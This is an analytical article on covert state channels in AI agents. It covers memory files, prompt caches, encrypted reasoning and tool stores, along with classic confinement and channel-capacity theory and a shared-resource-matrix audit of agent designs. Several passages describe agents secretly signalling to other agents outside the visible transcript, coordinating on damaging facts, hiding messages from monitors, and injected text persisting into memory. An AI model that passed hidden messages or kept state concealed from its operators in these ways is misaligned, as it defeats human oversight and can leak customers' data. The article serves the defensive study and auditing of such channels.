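# Covert state channels in AI agents: caches, memory, tools and files

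## How an agent built from separate model calls keeps state

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as repairing a piece of software or sorting a mailbox. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. Each request to it is a model call, and its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout the task. Only the ordinary program around the model, which engineers call a scaffold or a harness, connects one call to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

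The scaffold has to store the agent's state between calls. Some of it stays in the conversation, where a person checking the agent's work can read it, but the rest ends up in files, memory stores, caches and remote databases, where that person may never look. Information can pass through those places between calls, between agents or between customers. Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have called such a route a covert channel when it carries information it should not.

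### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex's scaffold first builds a prompt that contains a system message, definitions of the tools the model may call, standing instructions, a description of the agent's permissions, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's request. The model then writes either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.

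The scaffold runs that command, because the model cannot. It then appends the model's request and the command's output to the previous prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message without a tool call.

Codex resends the entire conversation with every request. OpenAI's interface lets a request point to an earlier response instead, but Codex does not use this option, mainly to keep requests "fully stateless" and to suit customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data. An agent of this sort can still have hidden memory. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "stateless" means only that the weights do not change during use. A working product also has the contents of the current prompt and external memory (logs, user profiles, documents and search indexes), from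 which the scaffold copies selected pieces into later prompts.

### Transcript and other state

It helps to write this down as a simple machine. Let T be the visible transcript, the record of prompts, outputs and tool calls that a reviewer can read. Let S be all the other state, meaning anything else that one call leaves behind and that can change the result of a later one. One turn of the loop is then:

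- prompt = build(T, S)
- answer = model(prompt)
- (result, S′) = tool(answer, S)
- T′ = T + answer + result

The third line matters most. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same form in its model of an agent. A tool takes in a store of data and some arguments, and returns an altered store and a piece of text. Only the text is added to the conversation, and any other changes the tool made stay in the store.

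S enters the loop twice, once when the scaffold builds the prompt and once when a tool runs. So two agents with identical transcripts can act differently at the next step if their stored state differs. The extreme case is the Ralph loop, which *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes. A short script repeatedly sends the same prompt with a fresh context each time, while the plan and the work are kept in files. T starts empty on every round, so only S carries progress from one round to the next.

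Stale documents in an agent's store can do far more harm than an empty store. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that used Torch, a software library whose commands differ between versions. The agents passed 75.6% of the tasks with documentation for the right version, 71.1% with no documentation, and 37.8% with documentation for other versions.

The line between T and S is not always clear. Codex passes some of the model's earlier reasoning back to it as a readable summary and a block of encrypted text, which OpenAI's server can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the most text it can handle in one call), Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is also encrypted. According to Bolin, this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. A reviewer can see these encrypted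 blocks pass from call to call but cannot read them without the key, so for the purposes of review they belong to S.

A complete log would not necessarily show what the model received either, because the prompt can differ from the log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores every event of a session in a permanent log but lets the scaffold trim, rearrange or summarise those events before the model receives them. Zhang and colleagues criticise many memory systems for assembling a prompt from stored pieces without keeping any record of the result. Recording file names does not help much, since a file's contents can change while its name stays the same.

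### One coding agent, two sessions

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test and returns the next day with a second request. This example is invented, but the scaffold's behaviour in it follows Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

At the start of the first session, the scaffold loads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, and the opening of MEMORY.md, a file where the model saves notes as it works. The model runs the tests, reads some source code and edits one file. It hands a search to a subagent, a second series of model calls with its own context window, and gets a summary back. It then installs a missing package, corrects a record in a test database on another machine, and adds a line to MEMORY.md about how to run the tests. Meanwhile, the scaffold writes each message, tool use and result to a log on the developer's computer.

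The second session starts with a fresh context window and none of the first conversation. Everything else is still there.

| What the first session left | In the first transcript | In the second transcript |
|---|---|---|
| An edited source file | The edit | The new text, if the agent opens the file |
| A line in MEMORY.md | The act of writing it | At most the line itself, without its origin |
| The subagent's search | The summary, without the steps behind it | Nothing |
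| An installed package | The command and its printed output, but not every file it created | Nothing, until some command behaves differently |
| A corrected database record | The request and the reply | Nothing, unless the agent queries the database |

The first transcript is a fairly good record of what the agent did, but the second is a poor record of why the agent does what it does, because half of the causes are in another file from the day before. Anthropic warns users about a mild form of this problem. If Claude follows a rule the user never wrote, the rule may have come from context that the scaffold added on its own.

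Rewinding can widen the gap. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the developer can rewind, but these copies cover only file changes, so the database record stays as the agent left it. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness across agent software generally. Rewinding a conversation does not reverse a database update, and restoring the files in a workspace does not restore the running processes that use them. After such a rewind, the developer continues a conversation that has no record of a change still in effect.

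Small details of the scaffold also determine which parts of S reach the model. Zhang and colleagues set nine tasks that each depended on one written rule, and ran each task four times. When they renamed Claude Code's rule file from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md, a name that other coding agents use, Claude Code ignored the file. On three of the tasks, it went from following the rule in all four runs to following it in none. According to Anthropic's current guide, Claude Code can read an AGENTS.md in place of a CLAUDE.md, so the experiment might come out differently today. The scaffold's version is also a piece of state, and few reviewers would think to check it.

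Engineers deliberately design agents to carry information between sessions, for benign reasons. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes an Anthropic post as saying that "Each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Anthropic's remedy was to have one agent set up the project and later ones leave material for their successors. According to AI Engineer (2026), that material includes a list of features marked when they pass their tests, a progress file, a setup script and the project's version history. Anthropic's *Memory tool* goes further and lets the model create, change and delete files that persist from one conversation to the next.

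*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) observes that an agent without stored state will retry approaches that have already failed. Zhang and colleagues found that agents with a well-organised project memory solved 64.6% of one set of coding tasks, while agents with no memory solved 44.4%. Wiping everything between calls would be a simple defence against covert channels, but hardly anyone would accept the resulting loss of performance.

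### Covert, storage, timing and side channels

Since persistence is normal, a route in an agent counts as covert only if it carries information although it was not meant to, or although policy forbids it. This definition combines two older ideas, because both kinds of route matter for agents. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a handbook for the US National Computer Security Center, adopts the Defense Department's definition of a covert channel as one through which a process transfers information in violation of the system's security policy. Butler Lampson, who raised the problem of confining a program in 1973, had in mind routes that nobody designed to carry information at all.

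Whether a channel is covert depends largely on the policy. Gligor notes that a route can be covert under a rule that forbids all traffic between two programs and legitimate under a rule that allows some. For example, MEMORY.md is a useful feature when both sessions belong to one developer's project, but it is a covert channel if the sessions serve two clients whose data must stay apart. An operator who has not decided what may pass between sessions has no basis for calling anything a violation.

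Gligor also argues that if a program may already give away its user's data through ordinary files and messages, there is little point in looking for exotic leaks before dealing with those open routes. This applies rather well to agents.

A storage channel is a covert channel in which the sender changes something stored and the receiver reads it. NIST's *covert storage channel* entry adds that the writing and the reading may each be direct or indirect. The indirect cases are easier to miss. In one of Gligor's examples, the UNIX operating system refuses to delete a folder that still has files in it, so a program with no right to look inside the folder can learn that it is not empty by trying to delete it. Millen (1987) had already made the general point that a system can control access to every file and still give information away through the error messages that deny access.

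In a timing channel, the receiver learns from how long something takes or when it happens. For example, when two programs share a processor, each can infer how busy the other has been from how long it has to wait. Gligor concedes that in theory timing channels and storage channels are not fundamentally different, because a timing channel also passes through some stored quantity, however briefly. The difference matters to a reviewer in practice because a storage channel usually leaves something to inspect, while a timing channel may not.

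A side channel leaks information through timing, size or some other by-product of normal operation, and needs no cooperating sender. GCVE's *Covert Timing Channel* entry gives the standard example of an encryption routine whose running time depends on its secret internal state, so anyone who times it learns something about the secret. AI services may have a counterpart in the prompt cache, which stores the intermediate computation for the opening of a prompt so that a later prompt with exactly the same opening runs faster. The speed of an answer then depends in part on what someone sent before.

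A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information without error, measured in bits per second or bits per use. One bit can answer one yes-or-no question. The folder that will not delete carries one bit per attempt, so passing on a 128-bit encryption key that way would take 128 attempts, and more if other programs kept disturbing the folder, because correcting errors uses up part of the capacity. A memory file can carry far more. Claude Code loads up to 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md when a session starts, so the maximum is roughly 200,000 bits each time, although ordinary prose carries much less. Capacity does not measure how important the information is, since even a single bit can reveal whether a merger is going ahead.

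### Who sends, who receives and who loses

"Hidden state" in agents refers to three quite different situations, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others.

One case is a leak between two unrelated customers of the same service. The service shares a cache or memory store between them, and one learns something about the other's data. The customer whose data leaks did not mean to share it and may have done nothing wrong. The provider's system needs examining, because the model's behavior has little to do with the leak.

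An outsider can also plant text that persists by hiding instructions in a web page or an email. When the agent reads them, they can end up in storage that later sessions will use, even if the model never decides to save anything. In the kind of agent that *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes, the scaffold saves each input, including tool replies, to a long-term database along with the action that followed. Costa and colleagues design their defence against such outsiders, who tamper with the data that tools fetch and observe the effects of the agent's subsequent actions. They assume that the user, the system's instructions and the language model are trustworthy.

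A defence that screens outside data but trusts the model was not designed for agents that leave information for other agents, whether for later sessions of the same project or for copies working in parallel. That trust is in doubt because the agents are both sender and receiver, and the operator who is supposed to supervise them doesn't know about the exchange.

Even here, one has to separate accidental persistence from deliberate signalling. Agents leave temporary files, half-finished edits and notes wherever they work, and later agents come across them. MITRE's *Covert Storage Channel* entry says that programs ordinarily set bits that other programs read, and that a channel is covert when those bits convey an encoded message. This definition is too narrow for a customer whose data has leaked, because an accidental leak does the same harm as a deliberate one. It is closer to the standard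 needed to accuse an AI system of passing secret messages. The evidence for that accusation should show that the first agent wrote something for another to read, outside what its task and permissions called for, and that the second agent used it.

Such evidence is hard to get. A researcher could delete the line in MEMORY.md about running the tests and repeat the second session several times to see whether the line made a difference, but this would not show why the agent wrote it during the first session.

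## Theory: confinement, channel capacity and what a bound on bits guarantees

The theory of covert channels mostly leaves out motive because motive is hard to prove. Security researchers ask how much information a program could pass on if it tried, and a sound upper limit covers accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones. Ideally, that limit is zero. Where zero is impractical, they accept a limit of some number of bits, and someone must then work out how much safety it provides.

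### A service that hides data in its bill

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that someone else owns, such as one that calculates taxes. The customer wants the result but does not want the owner to see the data. Access controls don't help, because the service has to read the data to do its job. Lampson called the task of preventing the service from leaking the data "the confinement problem". He argued that leaks are worse than bad work because a customer can produce wrong answers as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

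Some of the leaks on his list are crude. The service can store the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. Others are less obvious. Some systems don't let a program open a file for writing while another program is reading it, so a program can signal by holding a file open even if it has no permission to write anything. A program can also switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use to change the speed of the whole machine, which another program can detect. The service can even encode something from the customer's data in the amount it bills, because the owner has to receive a copy of the bill.

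Suppose the customer would accept any bill from $10.00 to $20.23. The service can then choose among 1,024 amounts, so the bill can carry 10 bits. If the service must round to whole dollars, only 11 amounts remain and the bill can carry about 3.5 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more drastic measures. The example still applies to language models. Many providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), so an agent that writes more raises its own bill.

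Lampson's rules first require a confined program to be memoryless, which means that it keeps nothing within itself from one call to the next. Given that, total isolation would be enough to confine it, meaning that the program calls no other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical, since even a request to the operating system counts as a call. He replaced it with transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be either confined too or trusted by the customer. Nobody can confine the operating system itself, so the customer has to trust it.

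Lampson proposed two further rules for the bill and the load on the machine. Masking lets the customer decide in advance everything the confined program puts into those channels. Enforcement makes the operating system hold the program to that decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk traffic. The customer therefore sets the bill, which Lampson admitted sounds absurd. Purchase orders work the same way, since the buyer names the price and the seller can turn down the job.

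An agent would have great trouble meeting these rules. The agent as a whole is not memoryless, even though its model is. It violates transitivity as soon as it sends a query containing the customer's data to a search company the customer has no reason to trust. Masking would require a fixed price and response time for every task.

Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He assumed his own short list of examples was complete only so that he could make a plausible argument. Analysts later developed systematic search methods, such as the shared resource matrix, which tabulates the operations that can change or read each shared item. For customers who could not afford full enforcement, Lampson proposed accepting some leakage and limiting the capacity of the remaining channels.

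### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer made the strict goal precise in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They modelled a computer as a machine that takes inputs from several users and shows each of them some outputs. *Noninterference*, a Purdue University lecture on the paper, stresses that they kept this model separate from the policy, so that one can verify the model against the policy. As SRI, where researchers developed the theory, summarises the policy, one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

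To write this down, let w be any sequence of inputs, some from a "high" user who handles secrets and some from a "low" user who may not see them. Let purge(w) be the same sequence without the high user's inputs. The system has the noninterference property if, for every w:

- low user's output after w = low user's output after purge(w)

In other words, the low user sees exactly what would have appeared if the high user had never touched the machine.

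This version protects what the high user does, but not secrets that were in the machine from the start. A scaffold could print a password stored before the session began and still pass, because no high input caused the printing. Later work on programs covers these secrets too, by requiring that two runs whose starting states differ only in their secrets give the low user the same outputs. Language model outputs are usually partly random, so for an agent the two runs must instead produce each output with the same probability.

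If one agent works for client A in the morning and client B in the afternoon, noninterference requires that A's data make no difference to anything B can observe. A shared MEMORY.md violates this requirement. A shared prompt cache is easier to miss because it affects only response times. A designer who counts only text as output could prove noninterference for a service that leaks through timing. The first thing to check in such a proof is its list of outputs.

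Noninterference is also too strict for much useful software. A login page violates it, because a visitor learns from each refusal that one guess was wrong. If there are a million equally likely codes, a single guess reveals only about 0.00002 bits on average, yet noninterference forbids this just as it forbids printing the code. One response is to allow controlled exceptions, as systems that attach labels to data usually do, and the other is to measure how much information leaks.

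### Counting the bits

The measurements come from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, set out the standard quantities for a channel whose sender puts in a signal X and whose receiver gets a signal Y:

- entropy: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)
- conditional entropy: H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)
- mutual information: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)
- capacity per use: C = max I(X;Y)

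Entropy measures how uncertain the receiver is about X before seeing Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty left after the receiver has seen Y, so mutual information is the uncertainty that seeing Y removes. Capacity is the highest mutual information the sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each signal. Shannon proved that codes can achieve any rate below capacity with an arbitrarily small chance of error, and that no code can reliably exceed capacity.

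Without noise, a free choice among k options carries log₂ k bits. Eight different tool calls can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways, so their order can carry at most about 15.3 bits. If four of the calls read files and the other four each edit one of those files after reading it, only 2,520 orders make sense, and the maximum drops to about 11.3 bits. The receiver must also be able to see the order. Another agent with access to the log could see it, but an outside customer usually could not.

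| Signal | Calculation | Bits per use | Uses for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, always read correctly | log₂ 2 | 1 | 128 |
| One of 16 file names | log₂ 16 | 4 | 32 |
| Order of eight tool calls | log₂ 8! | 15.3 | 9 |
| The same, with four reads before their edits | log₂ (8!/2⁴) | 11.3 | 12 |
| Yes or no, misread 10% of the time | 1 − 0.469 | 0.531 | about 241 |
| Yes or no, misread 50% of the time | 1 − 1 | 0 | impossible |

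If the receiver misreads a yes-or-no signal 10% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits, so the capacity is 0.531 bits per use. A 128-bit key then needs about 128/0.531 = 241 uses, including 113 extra uses for error correction. If each bit were sent just once, all 128 would arrive intact about once in 700,000 attempts. A real code would need somewhat more than 241 uses, because codes approach capacity only on long messages.

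When some signals take longer than others, Moskowitz and Kang divide the mutual information by the average time per use to get a rate per second, then find the mix of signals that maximizes this rate. In a noiseless channel with one signal that lasts one second and another that lasts two, a sender who uses them equally often gets 0.667 bits per second. Using the short signal 62% of the time raises the rate to 0.694, which is the capacity. The calculation is hard for timing channels in general, and even simple ones require finding the roots of a polynomial.

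Gligor reports such calculations for Secure Xenix, a hardened version of UNIX, on an IBM PS/2 computer. The channel that relied on whether a folder could be deleted carried about half a bit per second, enough to move a 128-bit key in a little over four minutes. A faster channel, at about 48 bits per second, used the system's table of file records. One program could fill the table, and another could detect that it was full.

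Under the same formula, adding noise to a channel or slowing it down reduces its capacity, but either one also hinders honest users. Moskowitz and Kang analyze a database in which every program with a copy of some data can veto a change to it, so a program with secrets can signal by vetoing. Random vetoes from the other programs would hide the signal. With 15 programs that each veto 10% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an honest update then takes about five attempts on average.

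### Secrets that an attacker can guess

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a substantial chance that a whole secret leaks. Suppose two faulty tools each handle a random 64-bit key. The first prints the whole key with probability 1/8 and otherwise prints nothing. The second always prints the first eight bits. Both leak 8 bits of mutual information per use, but an attacker who sees one output has a 12.5% chance of guessing the key on the first try with the first tool, and one chance in 2⁵⁶ with the second.

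Smith (2011) surveys a theory that measures uncertainty by exactly this chance. Lecture slides from Boston University give the definitions:

- vulnerability to one guess: V(X) = max p(x)
- vulnerability after seeing Y: V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) max p(x|y)
- min-entropy: Hmin(X) = log₂ (1/V(X))

Min-entropy leakage is the drop in min-entropy when the attacker sees the signal, which equals log₂(V(X|Y)/V(X)). By this measure the first tool leaks 61 bits and the second leaks 8, which describes the danger much better.

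The theory also gives a limit that holds whatever the attacker knew beforehand. Suppose the receiver can see only k different signals over the whole exchange. Since p(y) p(x|y) equals p(x) p(y|x), which is at most p(x), each signal adds at most V(X) to the sum for V(X|Y). So V(X|Y) is at most k times V(X), and a leak of b bits multiplies the chance of a correct first guess by at most 2ᵇ.

A bound on leaked bits guarantees a lot about large secrets but very little about small ones. One leaked bit raises a thief's chance of guessing a 128-bit cryptographic key from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to at most 1 in 2¹²⁷, which is still negligible. When both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, the same bit can raise the chance of guessing correctly from 50% to certainty.

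### Thresholds in bits per second

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, gave figures for acceptable leakage. It classed rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a system that leaks data as fast as a terminal prints it can hardly be called secure. It accepted rates below 1 bit per second in most settings, since removing slow channels that are deeply ingrained in a design could be very expensive. It also called for systems to be able to audit, where possible, the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

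These thresholds were practical compromises. Gligor found no specific policy behind the two lower ones and argued that the right limits depend on the data. In one of his examples, a system that processes 10,000 satellite images of crops has a channel of 10,000 bits per second. An hour of leaking would release about 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and he thought such a channel could be tolerable. In another, a system issues 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to be exempt even from the audit rule, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. For that system he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

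Bits per second is an even worse measure for agents than it was for the computers of 1985. An agent that can choose the order of eight tool calls once a minute could send about a quarter of a bit per second, a rate the Orange Book would usually accept but recommend auditing. If the agent does this only once a day, the rate is 0.0002 bits per second, which is below every threshold in the book. Yet the 15 bits sent that day could still identify one employee in a company of 30,000.

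### Short messages

Moskowitz and Kang proved that capacity can be misleading. In their example, a noiseless channel sends one bit per use, but each use takes twice as long as the one before, starting at 1 tick, then 2, 4 and 8. After n uses, the sender has sent n bits in 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The ratio of bits to ticks approaches zero as n grows, so the capacity is exactly zero, yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. They also describe a channel with zero capacity that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and pure noise afterwards.

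The mathematics is correct, but capacity describes the long run, and a thief can leak a short secret before then. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed adding a "small message criterion", which specifies the message length, transmission time and accuracy that the operator will tolerate. An operator worried about a 10-bit message, for example, has to decide whether it matters if the message takes a second or a week to get through.

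Moskowitz and Kang left the values to whoever runs the system, so their criterion is more of a template than a standard. It still suits agents better than the Orange Book's, because agent sessions are often short and the operator could count bits per task or per session instead of per second. But a limit of, say, four bits per session would still treat all four-bit messages alike. Moskowitz and Kang allowed for tightening the limit when the data become more sensitive, but that helps only if the operator knows which four bits the sender will choose.

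### Senders that choose the most damaging fact

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) takes up that choice. He returns to Lampson's service and supposes that the customer can neither inspect the billing program nor run it herself. She can check only that the bill looks roughly plausible. Masking is then impossible, and she can only bound the leakage by the capacity of one bill multiplied by the number of bills.

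Suppose the service and its owner are both strategic, meaning that each can reason about what the other will do. Suppose also that the record holds thousands of bits and the bill can carry one. A program that leaks an arbitrary bit might reveal whether a house number is odd, but an agent that understands the record could use the bit to reveal whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If the owner's agent would also think of that question first, the two don't need to use any of the channel's capacity to agree on what the bit means. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

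The bound on bits stays true in this story. What fails is the step from "few bits" to "little harm". Schroeder de Witt holds that the step is sound only if at least one of three further facts is true:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The two parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact available to them.

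Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is data compression with a shared codebook, but he thinks that objecting to it on those grounds misses the point, because he is concerned with what the sender chooses to keep when it compresses. That seems right, though it is less clear how much of the problem is new.

Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program, including one whose owner wrote it to leak the most damaging field in the record. Moskowitz and Kang likewise assume that a hostile program is already in place, and Gligor's comparison of crop images with encryption keys is about harm rather than bits. An ordinary program therefore shouldn't be treated as safe on the first condition just because it cannot reason, since its author can reason for it. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that a large literature already weighs leaks by their value to an attacker. What is new with learnt agents is that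 nobody has to pick the damaging fact in advance. One agent could find it in a record that no programmer had foreseen, and another could work out what to look for.

The third condition has a more serious gap. For example, a damaging fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of 1 bit. If a single yes-or-no signal reports the fact and the receiver misreads it 10% of the time, the capacity is 0.531 bits, so the condition is met. Yet the receiver can now guess the fact correctly 90% of the time instead of 50%. Capacity below entropy rules out reliable transmission, but 90% accuracy may be enough for an insurer or a blackmailer. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt asks that the channel carry almost no information about the fact, and that stricter wording is preferable.

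Rare facts make the condition even harder to meet. A diagnosis that applies to one patient in a hundred has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so the operator would have to keep the capacity per patient below that. With efficient coding, about 81 bits would be enough to show which of 1,000 patients have the diagnosis.

As for the second condition, two agents who agree on the topic may still disagree about what the signal means. If the receiver does not know whether a high bill means "yes" or "no" and has to guess, the bit is worthless. If they interpret it the same way 90% of the time, the misunderstandings act like noise, and a single message is as good as the noisy signal above. Agents with a common code do not need to agree beforehand on which fact is most damaging, because the sender can name one fact out of 1,000 in about 10 bits and give its value in one more. An operator should probably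 not rely on this condition unless the agents have very little in common, which rules out copies of one model.

The note reports no new experiments. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models converge on the same choices in coordination games, along with preliminary work suggesting that their success depends on shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge. These findings make the mechanism plausible but do not show that deployed agents pick out damaging facts and pass them on.

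He also argues that operators generally cannot remove every channel. Nobody can fully specify how a learnt agent behaves, and cryptographers have designed ways to hide messages that, under certain assumptions, a monitor with limited computing power cannot detect. The cryptographic results mostly concern monitors that only watch. None of the schemes he reviews is guaranteed to work in general against a monitor that changes the messages, which is roughly what Lampson's masking does. His argument is therefore more convincing for free text than for a narrow field such as a price, which the scaffold could set itself.

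He thinks more capable models will make the problem worse, because overseers will mainly get better at finding channels and reducing bits, while agents will get better at using the few bits that remain. Nobody has measured either trend. An overseer could use the same skill to work out which facts would do the most damage and keep them from the agent.

### What an agent without private state cannot do

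The cleanest remedy is still Lampson's memoryless condition. If nothing passes from one call to the next outside the visible transcript, there is no hidden store. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) shows what an agent loses under this remedy.

In the game of Hangman, a host thinks of a word and a player guesses letters. Baldelli and colleagues consider a host that sees only the public conversation, so the probabilities of its next reply depend only on the history so far and the player's latest message. They prove that no such host can guarantee both that its answers all fit one fixed secret and that the public history leaves at least two secrets possible until the rules of the game determine the secret.

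A single guess is enough to prove this. Suppose the board shows "_ a t", with "cat" and "hat" both still possible, and the player guesses the letter c. The host must say yes if the secret is "cat" and no if it is "hat". But the public history is the same in both cases, so a host that sees nothing else says yes with the same probability in both, and cannot be certain to answer correctly in both. Tossing a coin does not help, because the result would have to depend on a secret that the host no longer has.

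The proof works only if the host could really have had either secret, as when it picks a fresh word at random each time, but the theorem's wording does not make this assumption plain. A host that always plays "cat" does not meet the assumption, so it can keep nothing between turns and still give answers that fit a fixed word, which the player may be unable to identify. An agent without private state can therefore keep a secret that is built into its weights or that it can work out again from the conversation, but not one that it has just made up.

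Baldelli and colleagues also ran the game with four open-weight models, from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, and added a second game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns they split each conversation into branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal the secret, and in the others they asked whether a particular candidate was the secret. A run counted as consistent if the model confirmed the secret it had revealed and rejected the other candidates. Each model played each game 50 times.

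| Agent | Hangman, consistent runs | Hidden illness, consistent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Private notes, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |
| All earlier reasoning kept | 82–98% | 16–82% |

The public-only agents did badly, as the theorem predicts, but scored above zero, perhaps because a model that sees the same symptoms twice will sometimes pick the same illness both times. The existing memory systems mostly failed because they store what the participants said, and the host never says the secret word. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that these systems are no better than having no memory, which is slightly too strong, since one reached 50% in the illness game with the larger GPT-OSS model. Private notes helped enormously in Hangman, but in the illness game the smaller Qwen3 model often gave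 the secret away and scored only 18% even with its notes.

A reviewer can best use the theorem in reverse, to show that hidden state exists without having to find it. If an agent keeps a freshly made secret across many turns, and nobody could have worked it out from the visible transcript, then something outside the transcript carried it. In Codex, this could be the encrypted reasoning that returns with later prompts. Failure at the game is much weaker evidence that an agent has no hidden state, because agents with private notes sometimes failed too.

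A limit on stored state would have to be very small to prevent all hidden plans. An agent needs only about 10 bits to remember which of 1,000 equally likely words it has chosen, and the private notes in the experiment typically stayed under 100 tokens.

The exception for secrets built into the weights also matters because two copies of a model that favours the same word can each select it without exchanging anything. If a reviewer finds two agents acting on the same unspoken convention, the match alone doesn't show that a message passed between them, since they may just have the same training.

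Private state also has honest uses, such as letting a tutor withhold an answer or a negotiator withhold a final price. The agent has to keep these secrets from the person it is talking to, but the operator can still read and log the notes. The theorem therefore does not justify an agent keeping state that its operator cannot see.

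## Inspecting the design: where state can persist outside the transcript

An operator must find out where an agent keeps its private notes before logging them. Watching the agent work is unreliable because a test will miss any store the agent doesn't use during it. Security analysts can instead read the design and ask, for everything that two programs share, which of them can change it and which can detect the change.

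### The shared resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) gives a procedure for answering this question. The analyst first lists every resource that more than one program can use and splits each into attributes, because one program may see only whether a file is locked while another sees only its size. The attributes form the rows of a table, and the system's operations, such as opening or locking a file, form the columns. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it. If the system is described only in plain English, words such as "if" and "checks" usually indicate a read, and "set" or "replace" a modification.

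Next, the analyst looks for indirect paths. Suppose logging in reads the password file and changes a field that names the active user, and a second operation reads this field. The second operation doesn't access the password file, but what it reads may depend on the passwords, so the analyst adds an R for the password file to the second operation's column. In general, if one operation reads something that another modifies, the reader also gets an R for everything the modifier reads. The analyst applies this rule until no new entries appear.

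Only a row with both an R and an M can carry information from one program to another. For each such row, the analyst reaches one of four verdicts:

- The two programs already have a legal way to communicate.
- The receiver learns nothing useful.
- The sender and the receiver are the same program.
- A potential channel exists.

To confirm a storage channel, the analyst must also work out how the sender and receiver would start communicating and stay synchronized, which Kemmerer says takes imagination. For a timing channel, the receiver needs a clock and the sender must be able to change how long the receiver waits.

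Kemmerer's worked example, a toy system of files and locks, has a channel much like one on Lampson's list. A program that may write to a file but not read it can try to lock the file, and a failed attempt reveals that someone has it open for reading. On a real product, a secure front end for a computer network, the method found channels that typically carried 20 bits per second and at worst 5,000. The engineers then redesigned the product to block or slow these channels.

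### A matrix for a typical agent

The columns for an agent are fairly easy to list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, describes an agent as affecting protected resources through interfaces such as file access, command execution, network communication and updates to persistent state.

The column for the model call is hard to fill in because nobody can specify which parts of a prompt will influence the answer. Kemmerer had a similar problem with formal specifications that left a result undefined, and he advised assuming the worst and marking every variable as read. For an agent, this means marking an R for everything the scaffold puts in the prompt and an M for everything the answer can change. The indirect-path rule then fills most of the table. If an agent can read a secret file and post to a ticket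 system, everyone who reads the tickets gets an R for the secret file. Such entries are fair warnings, but they hardly help an operator decide what to fix first, so the table below lists only direct routes.

| Route | Writer | Reader | Lifetime | In the transcript | Rough capacity per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | Any request, through its opening | A later request with the same opening | Minutes to 24 hours | No, though the response reports token counts | 1 to 6 bits |
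| Conversation state at the provider | Each model call | Any run with the identifier or the encrypted item | 30 days, or no fixed limit | Messages yes, some reasoning and compacted history only in encrypted form | Thousands of bits or more |
| Memory store or vector index | The model or the scaffold | Later runs whose search finds the entry | Until someone deletes it | The write, if the model made it, and later the text without its origin | Thousands of bits per entry |
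| Instruction or notes file | The user, or an agent that can edit it | Every run that loads it at start-up | Until someone edits it | The edit, but not always the later loading | Up to 200,000 bits for MEMORY.md |
| Working directory and version history | Any command | Any run with access to the files | Until deletion, often longer in the history | Commands and output, but not every file they change | Millions of bits |
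| Package or web cache | Any download, and sometimes uploads | Any run that uses the same cache | Depends on the cache's settings | The command, but often not where the file came from | 1 bit for presence, far more with uploads |
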